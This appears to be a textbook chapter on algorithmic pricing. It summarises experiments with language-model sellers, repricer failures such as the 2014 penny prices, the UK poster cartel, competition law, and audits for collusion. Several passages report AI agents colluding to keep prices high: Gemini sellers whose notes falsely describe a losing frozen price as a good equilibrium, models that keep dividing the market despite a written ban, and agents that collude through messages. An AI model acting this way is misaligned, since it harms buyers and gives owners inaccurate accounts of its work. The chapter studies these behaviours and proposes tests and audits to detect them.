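Sellers in a real market may use different language models. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, studied this case using the cheapest model from each of four companies: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash. Lee set reasoning to the lowest level each company allowed. Four sellers, given a shortened form of Fish and colleagues' first set of instructions, set prices for 200 periods in a larger version of the same market. The competitive price was 1.33, the joint-profit price was 2.05 and the unit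 cost was 1.

Lee tested four markets with a single model, six with two sellers on each of two models, and one with all four models, running each market 20 times. The table shows averages for the last 50 periods. As in the Q-learning studies, a profit gain of 0% means competitive profits and 100% means monopoly profits. Lee counted a run as settled if prices changed in at most five of those 50 periods.

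| Sellers | Profit gain | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 3 |
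| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

The market with four GPT sellers had a negative figure, but its average price was the highest of all, so high that many buyers stopped buying. In 14 of the 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, and in two they fell below cost. GPT's notes contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to the other sellers, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last.

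The other sellers were also less likely to settle when GPT sellers were present. Without GPT sellers, 102 of 120 runs settled, but with them only 11 of 100 did. Six of the 60 runs with exactly two GPT sellers settled, so the table doesn't quite support Lee's conclusion that two GPT sellers out of four keep any market from settling. Longer runs might not have helped, since the all-GPT markets still hadn't settled at the end of a 300-period trial.

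This result does not necessarily hold for other OpenAI models. GPT-5 nano is very small, and Lee ran it with almost no reasoning. The GPT-4 sellers that Fish and colleagues studied kept prices and profits high, although each faced only one rival. Lee also expects the ranking of the four models to change as companies replace them.

### Why Gemini markets stopped at high prices

Every Gemini seller in every run opened at 3.00, and every Claude seller opened at 2.50. Both then cut their prices quickly, but after period 30 Gemini sellers changed their prices in only 8% of periods and Claude sellers in only 3%. Markets with Gemini sellers started at higher prices and usually settled at higher prices too. DeepSeek sellers benefited from this, reaching a profit gain of 87% alongside two Gemini sellers, compared with 24% on their own.

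In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices got stuck at 3.00, where the sellers earned less than half the competitive profit. Yet the model's notes described a stable cooperative equilibrium that no seller had a reason to leave. In fact, by Lee's demand formula, a seller that cut its price to 1.80 while the other three stayed at 3.00 would have earned about 16 times as much in that period. A seller that read only the notes would have believed that its software was doing well.

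Mixing models had no consistent effect on prices. The average profit gain was 31% in mixed markets and 40% in single-model markets, a difference that chance could explain. Two-model markets with Gemini tended to have higher profits than the average of the two models' single-model markets, while those with Claude but without Gemini tended to have lower profits. None of these differences is significant on Lee's main statistical test after correcting for the number of comparisons. For Gemini and GPT, the effect changed direction between the first and second days of runs. The most consistent result came from the market with all four models, where the profit gain was much lower than the single-model average on both days.

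### The seller that holds prices up earns less

Gemini raised prices more than Claude or DeepSeek did, but it earned the least of the three when they shared a market. Against DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79, but Gemini's profit gain was 59% and DeepSeek's was 87%. Against Claude, Gemini's profit gain was 88% and Claude's was 95%, although most of those runs ended in a tie. In the market with all four models, the profit gains were 9% for Gemini, 12% for DeepSeek and 16% for Claude. Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek in that market, although Lee ranks DeepSeek above Claude in every market.

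In any market of this kind, a slightly cheaper seller gets more buyers. The gap lasted because Gemini seldom responded to it. After period 30, when a rival newly undercut a Gemini seller, that seller cut its own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers did so 18% of the time. These weak reactions suggest that threats of retaliation did little to keep prices high, and that an owner who noticed this could profitably undercut. But most of the undercuts in Lee's data may have been small, so a large cut could provoke a stronger reaction.

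Earning less than a rival doesn't make Gemini a bad choice. Suppose one vendor supplies two of the four sellers, another vendor supplies the other two, and each has to choose between Gemini and DeepSeek. Lee's averages give the following profit gains, with the first vendor's sellers first:

| | Second vendor uses Gemini | Second vendor uses DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| First vendor uses Gemini | 72% / 72% | 59% / 87% |
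| First vendor uses DeepSeek | 87% / 59% | 24% / 24% |

A vendor's best response is Gemini if the other vendor uses DeepSeek, because 59% is better than 24%, and DeepSeek if the other uses Gemini. In the equilibrium with fixed choices, one vendor therefore uses Gemini and the other uses DeepSeek. This resembles the model of Amazon's price cycles, in which one seller resets and the other undercuts. In both cases, each would prefer the other to hold prices up.

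The case for DeepSeek over Gemini is weak, because the four frozen runs pull down the average for all-Gemini markets. The median gain in those markets was also 87%. Lee didn't run markets with three sellers on one model and one on another, so the table doesn't show whether a single seller would gain by switching models.

### Mixed pairs and a written ban

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, found no sign that mixing models protects buyers in a market with two sellers. The sellers chose how much of two products to make, and prices fell as total output rose. They could collude by splitting the products between them, each making only one. The researchers scored each run from 0 to 4 by how much more the sellers divided the market than they would in a Nash equilibrium.

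They tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 15 runs for each combination. Average scores for dividing the market were between 2.80 and 3.20 for pairs of the same model, and between 2.93 and 3.60 for mixed pairs. This agrees with Lee's overall comparison, although the two experiments measure different things. The scores don't show how much buyers paid, and an experiment with only two sellers can't reproduce Lee's four-model market.

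Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also added a ban on collusion and market division to the models' instructions. The average score barely changed, from 3.10 to 3.02, and for pairs of GPT-5 Mini it rose from 2.93 to 3.60. When a separate program monitored the market and imposed fines, the average fell to 1.82. So although changing a few lines of the instructions lowered prices in Fish and colleagues' experiment, telling a model not to collude does not guarantee that it will compete.

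### Stronger models and real sellers

Sellers in these experiments could influence each other only through the market. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which language models in a simulated vending-machine business had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. The experiment involved Claude Opus 4.6, a far more capable model than the ones Lee used. Sellers that can communicate can make an actual agreement, which is a different problem from matching a rival's prices. A forecast for language-model agents therefore has to account for their access to messages as well as to prices.

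Some companies have already begun to use generative AI for pricing; Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods. The fact that a company uses it doesn't show what happened to its prices. It would also be unsafe to apply the percentages from these simulations to such companies, because the simulated sellers had constant costs and no owner who could step in, and a price of 3.00 that drove most buyers away could last until the end of the run.

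## Testing pricing software and limiting the damage

The owner of real pricing software can run simulations before the software sets live prices, and can step in when prices go wrong.

### A test before release

The owner needs a copy of the pricing rule, an estimate of demand and a program that plays two rules against each other. The test has four steps:

1. Collect the rules that rivals might plausibly use, such as fixed prices, undercutting, matching, resetting and the main vendors' default settings. Include a copy of the seller's own rule, because a competitor may have bought the same software and left the settings alone.
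2. Run the seller's rule against each of them from low, middling and high starting prices until prices settle or repeat. Record both sellers' profits and the prices buyers pay.
3. Search for the rival rule that earns the most against the seller's own, since a rival that keeps experimenting may find it.
4. Repeat the runs with late prices, missing prices and a rival that leaves the market.

Suppose a seller in the running example is choosing between four pricing rules. Both sellers have a minimum price of 20 and a maximum of 120, and they take turns setting prices. The table shows this seller's profit per round once prices have settled. Where there are two figures, the first is for starting prices of 40 and the second for starting prices of 90.

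| Seller's rule | Rival undercuts by 5 | Rival matches | Rival uses best response | Rival charges 10% more | Rival picks its best fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undercut by 5 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,511 | 1,620 or 4,025 | 4,228 |
| Match | 1,600 | 2,800 or 4,050 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 4,050 |
| Best response | 3,403 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 3,853 | 3,730 |
| Charge 10% more | 1,716 or 3,300 | 3,600 | 3,602 | 3,600 | 3,300 |

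Undercutting earns the most against a rival that has worked out its best fixed price and the least against a copy of itself, so an owner who prepared only for clever opponents would miss its worst result. Charging 10% more looks safe against three of the first four rivals, but it earns the seller only 3,300 against a rival that fixes its price at 100, while that rival earns 4,500. The best-response rule earns at least 3,403 against every rival in this table, which makes it the cautious choice for an owner who knows nothing about the rival. However, it is the only one of the four rules that needs an estimate of demand.

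The starting price determines the result in three cells. If the seller undercuts by 5 and the rival charges 10% more, prices climb to the maximum when the seller starts above 50 and fall to the minimum when it starts below 50. A test from one starting price would have shown only one of these outcomes.

For a rule that reacts only to the rival's current price, the search in the third step only needs to try every fixed price. A rule with memory needs the full best-response calculation described for Q-learners, because a single forced price cut can make an exploitable rule look safe. The owner should also test against a rival that sets prices without regard to profit, such as one clearing its stock at a price of 20. Against that rival, the best-response rule earns 2,500 and the other three earn between 1,600 and 1,716.

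The owner of a pricing program that learns should test it over many runs, pairing it with programs from other training runs as well as its own. If the program is a language model, the owner should also reword its instructions and repeat all the tests.

### Late prices, missing prices and a rival that leaves

A delay does little harm to rules whose prices would settle anyway, but it weakens a matching rule. If the rival cuts its price from 90 to 67.5 and the seller matches it a day late, the seller earns 3,038 that day instead of 3,797.

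Missing data can do lasting damage. Suppose two sellers use programs that match each other's prices, and both charge 90. One program receives a blank message and reads it as a price of zero, so it drops to its minimum of 20, and the rival follows. When the data return, each program matches the other's price of 20, so both stay there. Each seller's profit falls from 4,050 to 1,600 per round. If the first program had kept the last valid price when it received the blank message, both sellers would have stayed at 90.

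A similar fault occurred at Informed, a repricing vendor. Pingoru's *Pricing errors for listings that have the Buy Box* (2018), a copy of the vendor's own report, explains that a small change to speed up the software left the seller's ID blank when the program checked who held the Buy Box. The check failed to detect when the user already held it, so the program kept cutting the price until it reached the minimum. About 200 users were affected. Engineers released two patches for the wrong cause before they found the right one, six days after the original change.

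To test what happens when a rival leaves, the owner needs to know demand without it. In the running example, an absent rival has the same effect as one whose price is just high enough that nobody buys from it. If the remaining seller charges p, that price is 90 + p/2, and the remaining seller sells 135 − 0.75p. It earns the most, 6,075, by charging 90. But if it uses an undercutting rule that raises its price only when a rival does, and a price war had brought its price down to 20, it would stay at 20 and earn 2,400.

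### From symptom to cause

Informed's fault looked like an ordinary price war to anyone who saw only the falling prices. Most symptoms have more than one possible cause, so the owner needs a check to tell the causes apart.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Deciding check |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | Two rules whose multipliers have a product above 1 | Hold the seller's own price still. In a spiral, the rival's price soon stops too. |
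| Slide to the floor | Two undercutting rules, or a program that doesn't recognise its own offer | See whether the program keeps cutting when no rival is cheaper. If it does, the software is faulty. |
| Saw-tooth | A resetting rule against an undercutting rule | Switch the resets off on randomly chosen days. If they cause the pattern, both sellers' jumps stop. |
| Stable high price | High costs, matching rules, demand estimates that ignore rivals, learned punishment or an agreement | Check costs, then vary the seller's own price at random. Run copies of both programs if possible, and read the sellers' messages. |
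| One seller always loses | A rule that the rival exploits, a wrong goal or higher costs | Calculate the rule's score against that rival. A score near 1 points to costs or demand. |

The owner then has to decide what to repair. The owner can start by applying the written rule to the recorded inputs by hand. If the results differ from the prices the program sent, the software is faulty, and changing the strategy won't help. If they agree, the owner may have given the program the wrong goal, such as Buy Box share. The program may also have a wrong model of the market, which the owner can test by varying the price independently of rivals and checking whether sales respond as the program predicted.

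A pricing rule can pass all these checks and still fail against one kind of rival. In the table of pairings, this appears as one low figure in an otherwise good row. The owner may be able to keep the rule and switch to another only when that kind of rival appears.

The hardest problem to notice is a pricing rule that benefits its owner but harms buyers. When two sellers match each other's prices at 90, their software works, has the right goal and scores well, but buyers pay 50% more than the competitive price. Neither owner would see a reason to investigate in the profit figures, so the test should also record the prices buyers pay.

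### The penny prices of December 2014

The best-known software fault in this field happened between 7 and 8 p.m. on 12 December 2014, when the repricing tool RepricerExpress sent wrong prices to Amazon's UK site and some goods went on sale for a penny. According to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014), the games retailer Go2Games had already shipped goods worth £10,990.78, for which it had received £146.59.

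The scale is uncertain. Business Insider's *Up To 75 Million Items Were Slashed To 1p* (2014) reported around 2,000 sellers, but its item count came from Feedvisor, a competing vendor.

The cause is uncertain too. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) blamed a self-reinforcing loop. In a statement printed in EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch*, the company's chief executive confirmed only that a problem had sent incorrect prices to Amazon, and he promised to keep investigating. Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* points out that the tool was supposed never to go below the seller's minimum price. Two undercutting rules would have stopped there, so a loop can't be the whole explanation. Whatever started the fall, the tool's safeguard also failed.

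RepricerExpress stopped sending wrong prices within about an hour, but at 11:08 p.m. it was still restoring the old ones. Amazon cancelled most of the orders but did not recall goods that had already shipped. Sellers who kept their stock in Amazon's warehouses suffered most, because Amazon could ship their goods before they noticed anything.

Amazon had its own checks for pricing errors, but sellers could opt out of them. As EcommerceBytes reported, Amazon had told sellers only the week before that it would end the blanket opt-out on 14 January 2015. From then on, sellers had to set a minimum and maximum price for each product, or Amazon would deactivate any listing whose price looked like an error. A minimum stored with Amazon can still block a price that is too low when the repricer's own minimum fails.

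### Price limits, alarms and manual control

A price floor should cover the cost of the product and the platform's fees:

floor = (unit cost + fixed fee) ÷ (1 − commission rate)

If the product costs $40 and the fees are the same as in the fly-book example (a 15% commission and a $1.35 closing fee), the price floor is $48.65. The floor prevents a loss on each sale only while the cost figures are up to date, and it doesn't prevent a price that covers costs but earns far too little.

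A price floor can also fail when shipping charges change. In 2017, Informed's repricer raised and lowered product prices to offset shipping charges that someone else had altered (Pingoru, *Incident involving incorrect shipping prices*, 2017). The vendor warned that correcting a shipping charge could push the price below the seller's minimum until the repricer updated it. The floor therefore has to apply to the total the buyer pays, including shipping.

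A ceiling stops an upward spiral, but it doesn't prevent prices that are below the limit and still too high for buyers. An owner who sets the ceiling at ten times the normal price, to be on the safe side, has little protection.

A limit on daily price changes gives the owner time to respond to errors. With a 10% limit, a £20 product could have fallen only to £18 on the evening of the penny prices, provided that something other than the faulty tool enforced the limit. But a price that rises by 10% every day still grows about 17-fold in a month. The limit also slows recovery, since a price that has fallen from 90 to 20 needs 16 days to climb back. Comparing each price with one the owner has approved, as well as with yesterday's, catches slow drift.

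Alarms should cover more than price. A sudden rush of orders or a long run of price cuts may reveal a fault sooner. In both of Informed's incidents, the first warning came from a customer, and in 2017 the vendor took almost six hours after that warning to halt repricing. An alarm won't catch a stable high price, because nothing changes. Alarms are also of little use if nobody receives them, for example on a Friday evening.

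Switching to manual control stops further automatic price changes but doesn't undo earlier ones. If a product is listed at a penny, pausing the repricer leaves it at a penny. To restore sensible prices, the owner needs a saved list of them and a way to send them to the platform without the repricer. Rivals can undercut a frozen price, so this is only a temporary measure.

After the 2018 fault, Informed added a check that compares the marketplace's data with its own records. The software runs this check as the last step before sending a price, and discards any price that fails. The check catches errors from many sources, but not errors in the stored records.

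### The poster sellers' "ignore list"

Software can do exactly what its owner wants and still help the owner break the law. Trod and one of its suppliers, GB eye, both sold posters on Amazon's UK site, and Trod complained that GB eye was undercutting it. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) later investigated, and its *Case 50223* (2016) reports that by 24 March 2011 at the latest, the two firms had agreed not to undercut each other when no other seller was cheaper.

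GB eye first tried changing its prices by hand on about 30 products, but this was too much work for its whole range. It bought a repricer and set it to charge 25p less than other sellers but to match Trod when Trod was cheapest. The employee in charge tried the software offline for a day and reported that it worked perfectly. It went live on 14 April, and he told colleagues that GB eye now had the same price as Trod on 99% of listings. Less than two weeks later, he found that the matching rule had raised the prices of some products to their ceiling, a fault that had not shown up in the offline trial.

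Trod used different software, which had an "ignore list" of sellers it wouldn't undercut. In April 2011, a senior figure at Trod accused GB eye of breaking its word. He threatened to take GB eye off the list and sell its posters at a loss.

The arrangement lasted until at least July 2015. The CMA fined Trod £163,371. GB eye had reported the cartel and paid no fine.

GB eye's rule undercut most sellers and matched one. A seller might choose the same rule independently after learning that one competitor always responds to price cuts. The firms' emails showed that they had agreed not to undercut each other, which prices alone couldn't have shown.

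### Agreements and independent decisions

UK law prohibits competitors from agreeing to fix prices and from engaging in "concerted practices", in which they coordinate without a formal agreement. The ban requires some common understanding between the businesses, according to a law firm's overview on Mondaq. A seller that watches public prices and decides alone how to respond is generally outside the ban, even if prices end up as high as they would under an agreement.

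That understanding needn't be explicit. The overview describes the Eturas case of 2016, in which the European Court of Justice ruled that Lithuanian travel agents could be liable if they knew that their shared booking platform capped customer discounts at 3%. A firm also can't escape liability by claiming that it didn't know how its software worked.

The CMA's *AI and collusion* (March 2026) warns about a "predictable agent", an algorithm whose reactions to market events rivals can foresee. Such algorithms may keep prices high without communication by following a price leader and punishing price cuts. The matching and coercive rules from earlier sections fit this description. If the CMA can't show an agreement or concerted practice, it may still be able to act through a market investigation, which doesn't require proof of a common understanding. According to the Mondaq overview, it can then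 order a firm to sell parts of its business.

Using the same vendor as a competitor carries a separate legal risk. The CMA warns sellers that they may break the law if they can reasonably expect a price recommendation to draw on a competitor's confidential data, even if nobody has told them it does. TLT's *CMA focus on AI and competition law* reports that in March 2026 the authority announced an investigation into Hilton, IHG and Marriott, which it suspects of sharing such data through a tool run by CoStar.

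For language models, the CMA suggests testing different wordings of the instructions and adding an explicit ban on collusion. A ban alone is weak protection, since it barely changed the models' behaviour in the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. A seller who adds a ban should rerun the tests to see whether prices change.

### Marketplace rules that reward price cuts

A platform can influence prices without seeing any seller's program, because it chooses which offers to show buyers. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) studies a rule that shows buyers only the cheapest offers. If sellers compete, the rule drives prices down to cost, and in the paper's model buyers gain overall as long as the platform hides no more than about 63% of the products. If sellers collude successfully despite the rule, buyers lose, because the lower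 prices don't make up for having fewer products to choose from.

In the running example, collusion can survive even if the platform shows only the cheaper seller and picks one at random when prices are equal. If both charge 90, each is visible half the time and earns 3,038 on average. A seller that undercuts slightly gets nearly all of the combined 6,075, but the price war that follows drives prices to zero instead of 60. The threat of that war deters undercutting if a unit of profit in the next round is worth at least 0.5 today. Without the rule, it would have to be worth at least 0.53, so the rule makes collusion at 90 slightly easier, and it also leaves buyers with one product instead of two.

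Johnson and colleagues therefore propose a second rule, which rewards a price cut for longer. A seller that cuts its price keeps its favoured position in later rounds, as long as it doesn't raise its price again and no rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. Suppose the margin is 27 and one of two sellers drops its price from 90 to 27. Its rival would have to charge less than zero to undercut it by more than 27. The first seller therefore keeps its position and earns 3,098 per round, which is more than its share from colluding, so no threat can deter it from cutting its price. With more sellers, each one's share from colluding is smaller, so a smaller margin is enough.

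In simulations with Q-learners, the simple rule lowered prices, but sometimes by too little to make up for buyers having less choice. The second rule lowered prices much further and sometimes raised consumer surplus (the difference between what a product is worth to buyers and what they pay) by more than 75%. These results come from simulations of one kind of learner, so real sellers may respond differently.

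A platform may also not want such a rule. If it takes a tenth of revenue as commission, it would collect 310 per round from one seller charging 27, compared with 810 from two charging 90. But Johnson and colleagues find that rules that help buyers can also raise a platform's profits, depending on how it earns money.

### Auditing for regret

An outside auditor can also examine a seller's records. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, by Hartline and co-authors, proposes checking whether the seller could have earned much more by replacing the prices it used with others. This measure, called calibrated regret, is close to the swap regret described earlier. In the running example, neither seller has any regret if both charge 60, but if both charge 90, each could have earned 506 more per round by charging 67.5.

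The auditor sets a threshold for regret, say 50 per round. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) defines the test so that a seller with suitable records and a regret of 50 or less should pass with high probability, and one whose estimated regret is 100 or more should fail. A seller whose result falls in between may pass or fail.

If a seller has always charged 90, its records don't show what it would have earned at 67.5. The original audit therefore required programs to try every price from time to time. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) relaxes this requirement by using the highest regret compatible with the data, so gaps in the records count against the seller.

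Failing the audit doesn't prove collusion. Two undercutting sellers stuck at 20 would also fail, because each could earn 900 more per round by charging 50, even though buyers have no reason to complain about them. Auditing only one seller can also miss high prices. In the earlier example of a learner facing a rival with random prices, the learner would have passed but the rival would have failed, because the rival could have earned more by always charging slightly less than the learner.

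Hartline and colleagues also show that a program can pass the test if the seller overstates its costs. In the running example, a seller that charges 90 against a rival at 90 would need to claim a unit cost of 45, which would make 90 its best response and reduce its regret to zero. An auditor therefore has to check the seller's invoices as well as its prices.
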